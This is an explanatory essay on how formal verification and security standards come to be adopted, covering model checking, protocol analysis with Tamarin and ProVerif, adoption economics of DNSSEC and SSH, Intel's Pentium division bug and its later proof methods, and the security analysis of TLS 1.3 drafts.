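# How formal verification and security standards come to be adopted in new computing ecosystems

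## Proofs, standards and what counts as adopting them

Formal verification uses mathematics, checked by a computer, to show that a design or program has a precisely stated property in every case the model covers. A security standard is a published set of security requirements that independent builders are supposed to follow. Engineers have had both for decades, but new kinds of computing platform usually spread first and get their proofs and binding rules later, often after an expensive failure. The delay depends partly on what these methods can do and partly on who pays for them. Earlier cases include processors, the web, smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) and internet-connected household devices. The newest platform is the set of protocols that connect AI agents (language models that act through software tools) to those tools and to one another.

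### A lock that two processes can both take

Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Suppose two processes share a bank balance, and only one of them may change it at a time. They coordinate through a flag in memory, where 0 means free and 1 means taken. Each process reads the flag and waits while it is 1. When a process reads 0, it sets the flag to 1, changes the balance, and then sets the flag back to 0.

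The specification here is that the two processes are never both in the protected part of the code. A property like this, which has to hold in every state the system can reach, is an invariant. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, write it as G¬(C1 ∧ C2) in temporal logic, a notation for statements about change over time. G means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and C1 and C2 stand for process 1 and process 2 being in the protected code.

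The program looks right and will nearly always work. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), in *Locks*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, give the sequence that breaks it:

1. Process 1 reads the flag and gets 0.
2. The operating system switches to process 2 at that moment, and process 2 also reads 0.
3. Process 2 sets the flag to 1 and goes in.
4. Process 1 resumes where it stopped, sets the flag to 1 again, and goes in too.

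A tester could run this for a week and never see the bad state, because the switch has to land between reading and setting. A model checker begins at the starting state, tries every step that either process could take next, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no new ones. Here it reaches the bad state after four steps and prints those steps as a counterexample. Clarke wrote that some people use model checking just for the counterexamples.

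A processor instruction called test-and-set closes the gap by reading the old value of the flag and writing 1 as a single indivisible action. A process that gets 0 back has the lock, and a process that gets 1 back tries again. The repaired system has three reachable states: neither process inside with the flag at 0, process 1 inside with the flag at 1, or process 2 inside with the flag at 1. None breaks the invariant, so checking all three is a complete proof for this model.

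Real systems are far bigger. A system of n processes, each with m possible states, can have up to mⁿ states. Ten processes with three states each give up to 59,049 combinations, and twenty give up to about 3.5 billion. Clarke and colleagues call this growth state explosion. They say plain enumeration can comfortably handle around a million states, and describe ways to handle more by simplifying the model, storing large sets of states compactly or exploiting symmetry.

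Theorem proving avoids enumeration by building an argument that a computer checks step by step. For the repaired lock, the argument rests on the statement that the number of processes inside equals the value of the flag. Both are 0 at the start. A process gets in only when the flag is 0, so no other process is inside, and its entry raises both numbers to 1. Leaving returns both to 0, and a failed attempt changes neither. The number inside therefore never exceeds 1, however many processes there are. But somebody had to think of that statement, and finding the right one for a large program is hard.

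Emerson attributes the industrial success of model checking to three features. It is automatic, it allows a separate team to do the verifying while developers keep working, and it finds bugs as well as confirming correctness. He points out that most programs are wrong, so a method that gives little help with wrong programs is less useful to a working engineer. He thinks this is one reason proof-based methods spread more slowly.

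Several tools recur in this field. TLA+ is a language for describing systems above the level of code. Lamport reports in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that engineers mostly use it with a model checker. Isabelle is a long-established proof assistant. People use it to write proofs about mathematics or software, and a small core program checks each step. Lean is a newer proof assistant that is also a programming language.

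### An attacker who controls the network

The lock fails through bad timing, but a security protocol has to withstand an attacker who causes bad timing on purpose. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) describes the attacker that most analysis still assumes. This attacker can obtain, alter or replace any message on the network, start conversations as a legitimate user, and receive messages from others. The attacker's only limit is being unable to break the encryption, which is assumed to be perfect.

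Their first example shows how much damage an attacker can do within those limits. Alice encrypts a secret so that only Bob can read it, and sends it in a message labelled with her name as sender and his as recipient. Bob is supposed to send the secret back, encrypted for the sender named on the label. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it. Bob follows the rules and returns the secret encrypted for the attacker, who reads it.

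The repair puts the sender's name inside the encrypted part, next to the secret, and Dolev and Yao prove that version secure in their model. They then show that adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol lets the attacker break it again. Because extra encryption sounds like an improvement, this result is a good reason not to trust intuition about protocols.

Working through such cases by hand quickly becomes tedious, so researchers automated it. Tamarin Prover takes a description of the protocol, the attacker and the desired properties. If its search finishes, it returns either an attack or a proof that covers any number of simultaneous runs. The search may not finish, because no algorithm can determine for every protocol whether it has the desired properties. *Automatic Verification of Security Protocols in the Symbolic Model* (Blanchet, 2014) describes a similar tool, ProVerif,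 which can prove secrecy and authentication for an unlimited number of sessions. Researchers used tools of this kind to analyze TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's main encryption protocol, before its release.

The symbolic model idealises encryption, which makes analysis somewhat less realistic but easier to automate. In the computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any probabilistic program. Blanchet describes this model as closer to real execution, but says its proofs are usually manual.

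### What a proof leaves out

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. A lock that never lets any process in also satisfies "never both inside". The repaired lock does let processes in, but *Locks* points out that one may still wait forever while others keep getting in ahead of it. The invariant allows this. Ruling it out requires a second property, that a process which tries to enter eventually does, and an assumption that the system keeps giving each process its turn. Sifakis, the third author of *Model Checking*, notes that a computer can check whether a set of requirements contradicts itself, but there is no consensus on what it would mean for the set to be complete.

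Assumptions can also be false, or become false. In 1981 Peterson published a lock for two processes that uses only ordinary reads and writes. It is correct if those reads and writes take effect in the order the program gives them. The proof is still valid, but modern processors relax that order for speed, so the algorithm fails on them.

Lamport warns that no model describes a real system completely, and that a correct high-level model does not prevent coding errors. The gap between model and system is smaller for hardware. Sifakis writes that engineers can generate exact models of circuits fairly directly from their design descriptions, and thinks this probably explains why model checking succeeded first for hardware. In 2009 he knew of no way to model hardware and software together in the same detail.

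The models used in security proofs usually leave out people. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes browsers that went to the unencrypted version of a site first and left users to notice whether encryption had come on. Most users could not do this reliably, and a proof about the encrypted protocol does not help someone on the unencrypted page.

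### What a standard requires

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, uses to show how binding a requirement is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a builder may ignore for valid reasons after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

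Conformance means that an implementation does what the standard requires. The difference between MUST, which marks a requirement, and SHOULD, which marks a recommendation, matters greatly for security because a product can leave out a protection marked SHOULD and still conform. A product that leaves out a protection marked MUST does not conform, but what happens to its builder depends on whether somebody tests for the protection and can reject the product.

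A product can also conform fully to a standard and still be insecure. WEP, the original encryption scheme for wireless networks, used its cipher wrongly, and because the flaw was in the official Wi-Fi standard, even a perfect implementation had it. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008, RFC 5218) still lists WEP as a success because it was easy to install and had no competitor.

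### Five stages of adoption

Two surveys of the same technology can produce very different results because they count it as "adopted" at different stages. It helps to distinguish five stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What a survey would count |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Anyone can read the specification and build from it | Finished specifications |
| Implemented | Mainstream products contain the feature | Products that support it |
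| Switched on | Some operators or users have turned it on | Live systems running it |
| On by default | New users get it without choosing it | Products that ship with it on |
| Enforced | Somebody refuses or penalises whatever lacks it | Refusals, fines, and what still gets through |

Thaler and Aboba make similar distinctions when they define failure. A protocol can fail because no mainstream product implements it, because nobody deploys or enables it, or because no application uses it. They would wait five to ten years before judging whether a protocol has failed.

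Technologies get stuck at each of these points. Secure versions of BGP, the protocol by which networks tell each other where to send traffic, were stuck near the first in 2006, when *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) found several designs but little adoption. Encrypted email got further but stalled where users had to switch it on. *H3* (2007), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog about the Thunderbird mail program, attributes this to users having to "enable modes" before they get any security, and proposes that a good protocol should have only one mode, the secure one. If this practitioner's hypothesis is right, the step that matters for ordinary users is the one from "switched on" to "on by default".

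The stages need not come in order, or at the same time for everyone. In the mid-2000s Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. HTTPS was therefore enforced for online shops when it was not yet even the default for other sites. Ozment and Schechter count fewer than 300,000 server certificates, which HTTPS needs, against 40 million registered names in .com alone, though the comparison is rough because a registered name may not have a website. The card companies acted as an enforcement point, a party that many others depend on and that can refuse whatever does not meet a rule, but only for sites that took card payments.

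Adoption of formal verification follows the same stages, though less neatly. First the method exists, and then someone builds a usable tool. A team tries the tool on one design, then a team runs it on every change, and finally a company refuses to ship when the proof fails. Outsiders can rarely tell which stage a company has reached.

### Why adoption stalls

Security is hard to sell because buyers mostly can't see it. The main case in Ozment and Schechter is DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the domain name system. That system turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Without signatures, an attacker on the network path can forge an answer and send the user to the wrong machine. Ozment and Schechter did not expect individuals to ask for software that checks the signatures, because few people understood the protections they already had. They thought the software was more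 likely to arrive as part of a routine upgrade.

The costs also fall on organizations that gain little. VeriSign, which ran .com, probably could not have signed every record with the memory its servers had. One study found that full deployment could multiply the bandwidth a registry (the operator of a domain such as .com) needs by two to three, and its author, who co-chaired the relevant IETF working group, saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for registries. Ozment and Schechter call adopters "losers" when their costs exceed their own benefits, even if their adoption leaves everybody together better off. Those who benefit could in principle compensate them, but the gains are spread in tiny amounts across millions of users, and nobody collects the money.

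A standard can fail to get started even when adopting it would leave nobody worse off. Suppose adopting costs 10 and yields 2 plus 0.2 for every other user who has adopted. The first adopter spends 10 to get 2, and adopting becomes worthwhile only once more than 40 others have adopted, since 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 10. If everyone in a network of 101 users adopted, each would get 22 for a cost of 10, but nobody adopts because whoever goes first would lose by it. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

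They list six ways past it, and the toy figures show what each has to achieve:

- A mandate on everyone needs a penalty above 8, the first adopter's shortfall.
- A partial mandate needs to compel only 41 users, after which the 42nd joins by choice.
- A subsidy of 4 lowers the cost to 6 and the threshold to 20 adopters.
- Bundling the standard with something else has to bring the first adopter more than 8 in extra value.
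- A single organisation with 50 users can adopt internally, since each of them has 49 partners and gets 11.8.
- Separate organisations can form a group of that size by agreeing to move together.

Protocols that prove who sent a message are harder to get adopted. Suppose Bob starts checking signatures on his email. If he accepts unsigned messages, forgeries still get through and he gains almost nothing, but if he rejects them, he is cut off from everyone who hasn't adopted. If that loss is 0.1 for each non-adopter among his 100 partners, the threshold for adopting rises from 40 to 60.

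SSH, which lets administrators control remote machines securely, avoided these problems. It worked almost exactly like the commands it replaced, and organisations used it mainly on their own servers, so they got the full benefit without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Internal adoption doesn't always spread, though. Organisations also used IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic, as the basis of private networks for staff. That use didn't benefit outsiders, and IPsec spread little further.

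The model has predicted poorly in its own main case, DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter expected that government subsidies for software, a partial mandate on US agencies and bundling with other protocols would together be enough for widespread adoption, and doubted only how fast it would happen. Eighteen years later, *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), published by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, still called the pace of adoption lacklustre after some 30 years. The model explains well why a useful standard might go unused, but it gives no way to measure the threshold for adoption, so it can't be used to tell in advance whether particular measures will be enough.

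Thaler and Aboba examined what successful protocols had in common. In their case studies, the most important factors were that the protocol met a real need at an acceptable cost and that early adopters benefited even though the rest of the internet had not changed. Adoption was easiest where the people who had to do the work also benefited from it. Technical quality mattered little at first. RADIUS, a protocol for checking users' logins, beat a rival with better encryption because its code and specification were open earlier. Thaler and Aboba chose and scored this handful of cases themselves, so their ranking of the factors is informed judgement rather than measurement.

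Security was found to be unimportant to a protocol's early success, and the proposed reason is that attackers take little interest in a protocol until it has enough users to be worth attacking. The web's protocol took off while sending some passwords unencrypted, and security became an issue only later. By that point many people depend on the flawed version, so it matters whether the designers left room to change it. The first version of SSH had a serious weakness, which a second version fixed. Some early online multiplayer games had no such room, and they died after attracting players but failing to keep out cheats.

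## Intel's division bug and proof in processor design

In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's newest processor, the Pentium, sometimes gave wrong answers when it divided. The bug cost Intel $475 million, and early in 1995 the company set up a research group for formal verification. Processor arithmetic later became one of the few areas in industry where proof has replaced much of the testing.

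### How the Pentium divided

Earlier Intel processors divided much as people do on paper, producing one binary digit of the quotient per step. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT, which produces two per step. Each step picks a base-4 digit of the quotient, subtracts that digit times the divisor from what is left of the dividend (the partial remainder), and multiplies the result by 4 for the next step.

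Finding the exact digit every time is slow. SRT allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one that was too big. In decimal, somebody dividing 58 by 2 might guess 3 for the tens digit. Since 30 × 2 is 60, this leaves a remainder of −2. The next digit is then −1, and 30 − 1 gives the right answer, 29. Because a guess only has to be close, the processor can look it up in a table using only the leading bits of the partial remainder and the divisor.

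The Pentium's table had 2,048 cells, each holding a digit from −2 to 2. The method works as long as the partial remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. Suppose it is 2.5 times the divisor. The table should return 2, which makes the next partial remainder (2.5 − 2) × 4 = 2 times the divisor, still in range. If the table returns 0 instead, the next partial remainder is 2.5 × 4 = 10 times the divisor, and no later digit can bring it back into range.

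*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip under a microscope, finds 16 cells in the Pentium's division lookup table that held 0 and should have held 2. To save time, the Pentium put off carrying digits when it added, so a lookup could land one cell too low. The table's edges had to allow for this, and Intel shifted one edge that should have stayed in place. Eleven of the cells caused no errors because choices made elsewhere in the table happened to keep the calculation from reaching them. The calculation reached the other five only after a run of unlucky carries, in about one random division in 9 billion.

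Tim Coe, an engineer who worked out the Pentium's method from its wrong answers, found the best-known failing case:

| | 4195835 ÷ 3145727 | 4195835 − 3145727 × (that quotient) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449136241 | 0 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068902038 | 256 |

The flawed quotient is too small by about 0.0000814. Multiplying that by 3,145,727 gives the missing 256.

Intel blamed the bug on a script that dropped some entries while copying the table onto the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this explanation because the pattern of missing cells fits a mathematical mistake in the table's boundary, not a copying error. The Pentium had a built-in circuit for testing the table, but it could confirm only that each chip held the table Intel intended, and that table was wrong. Intel fixed the bug by filling every unused cell with 2, which removed the faulty boundary and made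 the table's circuitry about a third smaller.

### From a wrong reciprocal to a recall

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. As he recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), in June 1994 one of his counts of primes disagreed with the published value. He spent the summer searching his 3,000 lines of code and found a compiler bug, which he thought for a time was the cause. In October a new discrepancy appeared, and he traced it to the reciprocal of 824,633,702,441.

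He then ruled out the other possible causes. The error appeared in a second programming language, in a spreadsheet, and on a colleague's Pentium with a different motherboard, but not on the older 486. On 22 October he reproduced it on a display model in an office supply store.

Nicely called Intel's technical support on 24 October. Six days later he still had no explanation, so he emailed a dozen writers and magazines. An Intel manager then told him that the company had already found the flaw in its own tests and had samples of corrected chips. The trade press reported the flaw on 7 November, and CNN reported it about two weeks later.

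Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. IBM, which also had a competing processor, stopped shipping its Pentium computers on 12 December. On 20 December Intel (1994) told investors it would replace flawed chips on request. Intel's *1994* annual report puts the pre-tax charge for replacements and written-off stock at $475 million. Intel's profit for the quarter was $372 million, down from $594 million a year earlier, as The Moscow Times reported in *'Minor' Chip Flaw*.

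The harm to users was probably tiny. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM suggested that it could hit customers every few days. Nicely thought Intel was closer to the truth. Roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without anyone else noticing the error. His workplace later kept two flawed machines in public use and offered a reward to anyone who ran into the error in ordinary work. Nobody claimed it in five years. But anyone with a spreadsheet could reproduce Coe's example, and Intel's replacement policy made people angry, so Intel's losses came far more from lost trust than from wrong answers.

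### Why proof followed

Intel paid for a bug that it could have prevented, whereas registries adopting DNSSEC would have paid for protection that mostly benefited other people. Intel also didn't have to wait for other companies, since a proof about its own divider is just as useful if every competitor sticks to testing. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a talk by an Intel engineer, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug could by then cost $12 billion, given how many more chips Intel was selling.

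Repairing a chip after sale was also hard. The Pentium kept its microcode (the low-level instructions built into the processor) in memory that Intel could not change. Developers could work around the flaw by recompiling their programs to check each divisor for the dangerous bit pattern, but Nicely estimated the slowdown at perhaps 20 percent. Intel made later chips easier to repair. The Pentium Pro of 1995 could load small microcode patches, a feature Intel had added for debugging and came to value for fixing bugs.

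The research was also ready. According to O'Leary, Intel and an industry research consortium funded academic work from 1990 to 1994 on symbolic trajectory evaluation and on relatives of binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for storing logical formulas.

Arithmetic also has a specification. IEEE 754, the 1985 standard for floating-point numbers, defines what a basic operation must return, down to the last bit. O'Leary writes that specifications this clear are "more valuable than gold", and that for most other functions engineers have only English text, tables, diagrams and pseudo-code.

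### Symbolic trajectory evaluation

Ordinary simulation sets every input of a circuit to 0 or 1 and checks the output. In *Formal Methods at Intel*, Harrison (2011) shows how symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE) improves on this, using the example of a seven-input AND gate, which outputs 1 only if all seven inputs are 1. Testing the gate exhaustively with ordinary simulation takes 2⁷ = 128 runs.

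STE adds a third value, X, for "unknown". If one input is 0 and the other six are X, the output is 0 whatever the six values are, so that single run covers 64 of the 128 cases. Seven such runs, each with the 0 in a different position, cover every case that contains a 0. An eighth run, with all inputs at 1, completes the proof.

STE can also simulate with variables in place of numbers. Given inputs a and b, an AND gate outputs the formula a ∧ b. One run with seven variables would cover all 128 cases, but on a large circuit such formulas grow too big to handle. Combining the two ideas keeps the formulas small. Three yes-or-no variables have 2³ = 8 combinations, one for each of the eight runs above, so the tool can do all eight at once with formulas in only three variables.

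For a real circuit, an engineer writes a property of the form "if the inputs are like this now, the output will be like that n clock cycles later". The tool simulates those n cycles, compares the resulting formula with the required one, and reports which inputs cause any difference. Unlike plain model checking, it does not have to visit every state the processor can reach. If the output is X, the engineer has left too much unknown and has to supply more detail.

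A whole multiplier is too big for one STE run, so engineers split it into stages. O'Leary's example computes A × B + C. The circuit breaks B into digits, multiplies A by each digit, adds the shifted products and then adds C. If A = 5, B = 13 and C = 2, then B in base 4 is 3 × 4 + 1. The products are 15 and 5, their shifted sum is 15 × 4 + 5 = 65, and adding C gives 67. STE checks each stage bit by bit. A theorem prover then shows that the stages together always give A × B + C.

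In *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*, Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2001) used this combination on a floating-point adder from an Intel processor. They had to divide the job into several hundred cases to keep the formulas within the tool's capacity. They first tested the circuit against a reference model, and disagreements at that stage usually came from mistakes in the model or in their description of the circuit's signals. They could also have copied a circuit bug into the model, so they checked the model separately against a formal version of IEEE 754.

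### From one unit to the execution engine

Intel's new group verified blocks of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit in 1995 and 1996. In 1997 another bug became known, this one in a Pentium Pro instruction that converts floating-point numbers to integers. The group verified the complete unit in 1997 and 1998, and production use began in 1999.

In 2001, Jones and colleagues usually began a proof only after checking a circuit by simulation. For the Core i7, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel used formal verification in place of testing to check the execution engine, as they described in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009). The execution engine carries out micro-operations, the small steps into which a processor breaks each program instruction. By 2016, O'Leary counted more than 3,500 micro-operations with formal specifications,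 and over a million lines of specifications and scripts. Engineers ran these on designs that kept changing until a few weeks before manufacture.

An effort of that size is worthwhile because Intel can reuse proofs across related processors. Many of its arithmetic proofs are adapted from those for the Pentium 4, with changes for each new design. "The cost of verifying is less important than the cost of re-verifying," O'Leary writes. To make reuse easier, his colleagues keep signal names and timings in a separate layer, so they don't always have to change the specification when the circuit changes.

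### Where adoption stopped

One formal method, equivalence checking, did spread across the industry. It proves that two versions of a design behave identically, such as the code that describes a circuit and the circuit produced from it. Nobody has to write a specification, because the earlier version serves as one.

Property checking, where engineers write the properties themselves, spread much less, even inside Intel. *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues, 2017) found that the company's specialists worked in small areas and covered only a small part of the designs that formal tools could handle. Designers considered the method esoteric. Managers were used to weekly pass rates from simulation, but a proof gave them no progress figures until it finished.

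To change this, the graphics group built a tool that automated the setup, wrote ready-made properties for common components, and trained about 85 engineers in two weeks. It also broke proofs into smaller goals that managers could track, and made project milestones depend on finishing them. In 12 weeks the engineers found just over 80 bugs in a design that had already been through a major round of simulation. One was in a circuit that shares two output ports among three requesters. Under a particular pattern of traffic, one requester would never get a port, the same kind of starvation that a correct lock can allow.

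KiranKumar and colleagues calculate a return 220 times that of simulation. The bug count is firmer evidence, because the calculated return depends on their estimates of how long simulation would have taken to find the same bugs, and they admit that sceptics might call those estimates biased.

The main source for the industry as a whole is a long-running survey by Siemens, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that, in a survey round before 2024, 35 percent of chip designs used property checking and 32 percent used automatic tools that generate their own properties. Growth has been slow. Siemens (2019) found that use of property checking had grown 5.4 percent a year since 2012, a rate that would double it in about 13 years.

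Even 35 percent probably overstates how much of the industry's design work is checked by proof. The survey counts a project as a user even if it checks only a small part of its design this way, so the Intel graphics group would have counted before its campaign. Until 2022, Siemens also recruited respondents from industry lists that included members of its own training site (*Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, 2026), and these members may be keener on new methods than most.

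Projects with more at stake do use formal verification more often. Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification In Crisis*, a sponsored article from a formal-verification firm, draws on the same survey and reports that about half of projects above 10 million gates use property checking. Almost 25 percent of projects for FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reprogram after manufacture, use it. The difference fits the idea that costly repair encourages proof, though FPGA designs have also tended to be smaller and simpler.

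More formal checking has not meant fewer failed chips. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026), only 5 percent of chip projects reported a design that worked the first time it was manufactured, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Siemens does not claim to know the cause, but its researchers suspect that more failures now arise from interactions between hardware, firmware and software, where a product can fail even if each part passes its own proofs.

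### Would Intel have done it anyway?

The bug may only have sped up a change that was already coming. Intel was paying for the research four years before Nicely's email, and the title of Fix's *Fifteen Years of Formal Property Verification in Intel* (2008) implies a start around 1993. IBM did not have to pay for the Pentium recall, but its formal work also grew from a specialised side activity into a core method, according to Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*.

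Other evidence suggests that the bug did hasten Intel's adoption of formal verification. Intel formed its research group within months of the recall, and Harrison, who worked on verification there, says the bug "considerably" improved investment. Neither point proves that Intel would otherwise have waited. IBM's engineers had also seen what the bug cost Intel.

The objection is mostly right about the direction of change, but the bug most likely affected its speed and made floating-point arithmetic the starting point. It could have these effects because a workable method and an exact specification already existed. In graphics, more than twenty years later, Intel still needed training, better tools and managers' deadlines to adopt formal verification, despite its expensive experience with the bug.

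## TLS: from repairs after attacks to analysis before release

Intel could decide on its own to prove its dividers correct, but Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has no single owner. A working group of the IETF writes the standard, separate teams build it into browsers and servers, and site operators choose which versions to run. For almost twenty years, the group published versions of TLS, researchers broke them, and the group repaired them. The group began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014 and asked researchers to attack the drafts before publishing the standard in 2018.

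### How a browser and a server agree on a key

TLS has two main parts. In the handshake, a browser (the client) and a server agree on secret keys, and the client checks that it has reached the right server. The record protocol then uses those keys to encrypt the data and detect tampering.

The client and server have to agree on a key over a network that an attacker can read, and they normally do this with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Suppose both know the prime 23 and the base 5. The client picks the secret number 7 and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The server picks 3 and sends the remainder for 5³, which is 10. The client then raises 10 to the power 7, the server raises 17 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 14 when they divide by 23. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but neither secret. Anyone could find secrets this small by trial and error, but at the sizes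 TLS uses, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

The client still doesn't know who sent the 10. An attacker in the middle could run one exchange with the client and another with the server, and read everything. A full TLS 1.3 handshake therefore adds proof of identity:

1. The client sends a random number, a list of the encryption methods it supports, and its Diffie-Hellman value.
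2. The server picks a method and replies with its own random number and Diffie-Hellman value. Both sides can now compute keys, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends its certificate, in which an organisation that the browser trusts vouches for the server's public key. It signs the conversation so far with the matching private key.
4. The server sends a checksum of the whole conversation, computed with a key from the exchange. The client checks the signature and the checksum, and replies with a checksum of its own.

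An attacker who replaces the value in step 2 cannot produce the signature in step 3. An attacker who deletes the stronger methods from the client's list also fails, because the two sides then have different records of the conversation. The random numbers make every conversation different, so an old signature is not valid in a new one.

A client can skip the certificate if it already has a pre-shared key, either from an earlier connection or installed on both devices in advance. It can then send data in its first message. But an attacker can record that data and send it again, so applications that use this feature need their own protection against repeats.

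### Release, break, patch

Netscape released the first public version of TLS, then called SSL, in 1995. The IETF took it over and published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. Van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, calls the process in those years "design-release-break-patch". Her history draws on *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, a 2016 paper she wrote with Kenneth Paterson.

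Patches often blocked only the specific attack that had prompted them. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could work out a connection's secret by sending a server many altered copies of the encrypted secret and watching for one particular error message. TLS 1.0 had the server continue with a random value instead of reporting the error. A more secure format for the encrypted secret was available by TLS 1.1, but the group kept the old one so that new versions would work with earlier ones. Researchers then found other signals that revealed the same information, and were still reviving the attack in 2016.

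Something similar happened with the padding that TLS added to data before encrypting it. The repair in TLS 1.1 left a small timing difference, which the group knew about but thought nobody could exploit. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited it. The definitive patch took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library.

The attack that mattered most for formal analysis combined several handshakes. TLS 1.2 allowed a second handshake inside an existing connection. In 2009 researchers found that an attacker could open a connection to a server and splice a victim's handshake onto it, so the server treated the attacker's earlier data as the victim's. The IETF issued a mandatory extension that tied the two handshakes together. In 2014 the Triple Handshake attack got around the extension by using three handshakes. By then several teams had published proofs that the TLS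 handshake was secure, but van der Merwe notes that no analysis had fully considered how the different kinds of handshake interact.

She also finds that the people who built and ran TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a weak part of it. Researchers had known of flaws in the RC4 cipher for more than 15 years, yet people commonly responded to a 2011 attack on another encryption mode by switching to RC4. A 2013 attack on RC4 needed about 2³⁴ (17 billion) encryptions of the same browser cookie, too many to be practical. Van der Merwe and her colleagues recovered passwords with between 2²⁴ and 2²⁸ encryptions (17 million to 268 million). The IETF prohibited RC4 in 2015, and the major browser makers disabled it.

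Even a good repair protected only the sites that installed it. In February 2018, a survey of up to 150,000 popular sites found that about 90 percent still supported TLS 1.0 and about 3.5 percent still supported SSL 2, which the IETF had deprecated in 2011. Leaving an old version switched on is risky even if ordinary visitors never use it, because one of the 2016 attacks used a server's SSL 2 support to break connections made with newer versions.

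### Why the order changed

Van der Merwe attributes the change to better tools, closer involvement of academics and different incentives.

TLS 1.2 had been hard to analyze partly because of its design. The usual definition of a secure key exchange requires that an attacker cannot tell the real key from a random one. TLS 1.2 encrypted the last handshake messages with the same keys that later protected the data, so an attacker could tell the two apart by testing a candidate key on those messages. In 2012 researchers had to invent a new definition before they could prove parts of the real handshake secure. Automated tools also improved. Tamarin could handle Diffie-Hellman exchanges, and researchers could adapt their models when the protocol changed.

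Tools can't fully explain the shift to analysis before release, because the first version of ProVerif dates from 2001, well before TLS 1.2. Two striking attacks in 2011 and 2012, both from hackers outside academia, also prompted a great deal of academic research on TLS. The working group then brought researchers into the design through workshops in 2016 and 2017, and made choices that simplified the researchers' proofs, such as using separate keys for the handshake and the data in TLS 1.3.

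From its seventh draft, TLS 1.3 took much of its cryptographic core from OPTLS, a protocol that Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed to be simple and modular. OPTLS assumed that servers had certificates for long-term Diffie-Hellman keys, but few did. The group first planned to have each server sign such a key with its ordinary certificate. But an attacker who gained access to the signing key just once could have impersonated the server for a long time, so the group required a fresh signature in every handshake, even though this made handshakes somewhat slower.

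Under the old process, researchers gained most by breaking a version already in use. With open drafts, they could publish an attack or a proof and also change the standard before anyone depended on it.

Van der Merwe took part in this work, and a before-and-after comparison of one protocol cannot show how much each cause contributed. Speed probably mattered too. Google's faster protocol, QUIC, put pressure on the group to shorten the handshake, and TLS 1.3 let a client send data after one round trip instead of two. Sites that adopted it therefore got faster connections as well as better security, an immediate benefit of the kind DNSSEC had lacked.

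### Three analyses of the drafts

In 2016 Cas Cremers, van der Merwe and two colleagues modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, with an attacker who controls the network. They found that keys stay secret and both sides agree on them when full handshakes, resumed handshakes and early data occur in any combination. The team then added to the model a feature planned for draft 11 that lets a server ask the client to prove its identity after the handshake.

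With that addition, they found an attack. A client's signature was not tied firmly enough to one connection, so a malicious server could pass it on to another server and impersonate the client there. Draft 11 included a fix. Another team studied draft 10 at about the same time in the computational model, which treats encryption more realistically, and did not report this attack. Van der Merwe presumes this team left the feature out because it was not yet officially part of the draft.

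Most servers would go on supporting TLS 1.2 alongside 1.3, so an attacker might use the old version to attack the new one. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi examined this possibility for draft 18 in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate* (2017). Their ProVerif model treats weak cryptography as breakable. For instance, a weak Diffie-Hellman group has only one element, so the attacker knows every key derived from it. They also found two vulnerabilities in how clients authenticate early data, and these findings influenced drafts 7 and 13.

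They also used a tool called CryptoVerif to produce the first machine-checked proof of TLS 1.3 in the computational model. The tool searches for a series of changes that turn the protocol into one that is trivially secure, and shows that an attacker has almost no chance of noticing each change. The proof holds if the encryption methods meet standard assumptions about their strength. CryptoVerif needs human guidance for a protocol this complex, but updating its script for a new draft is easier than updating a handwritten proof.

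The Tamarin team later modelled draft 21, including every type of handshake, in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017). The team modelled six of the eight properties the draft required. They left out hiding each side's identity from eavesdroppers and preventing attackers from forcing a connection onto older versions or weaker methods. Bhargavan and colleagues had already covered the second of these.

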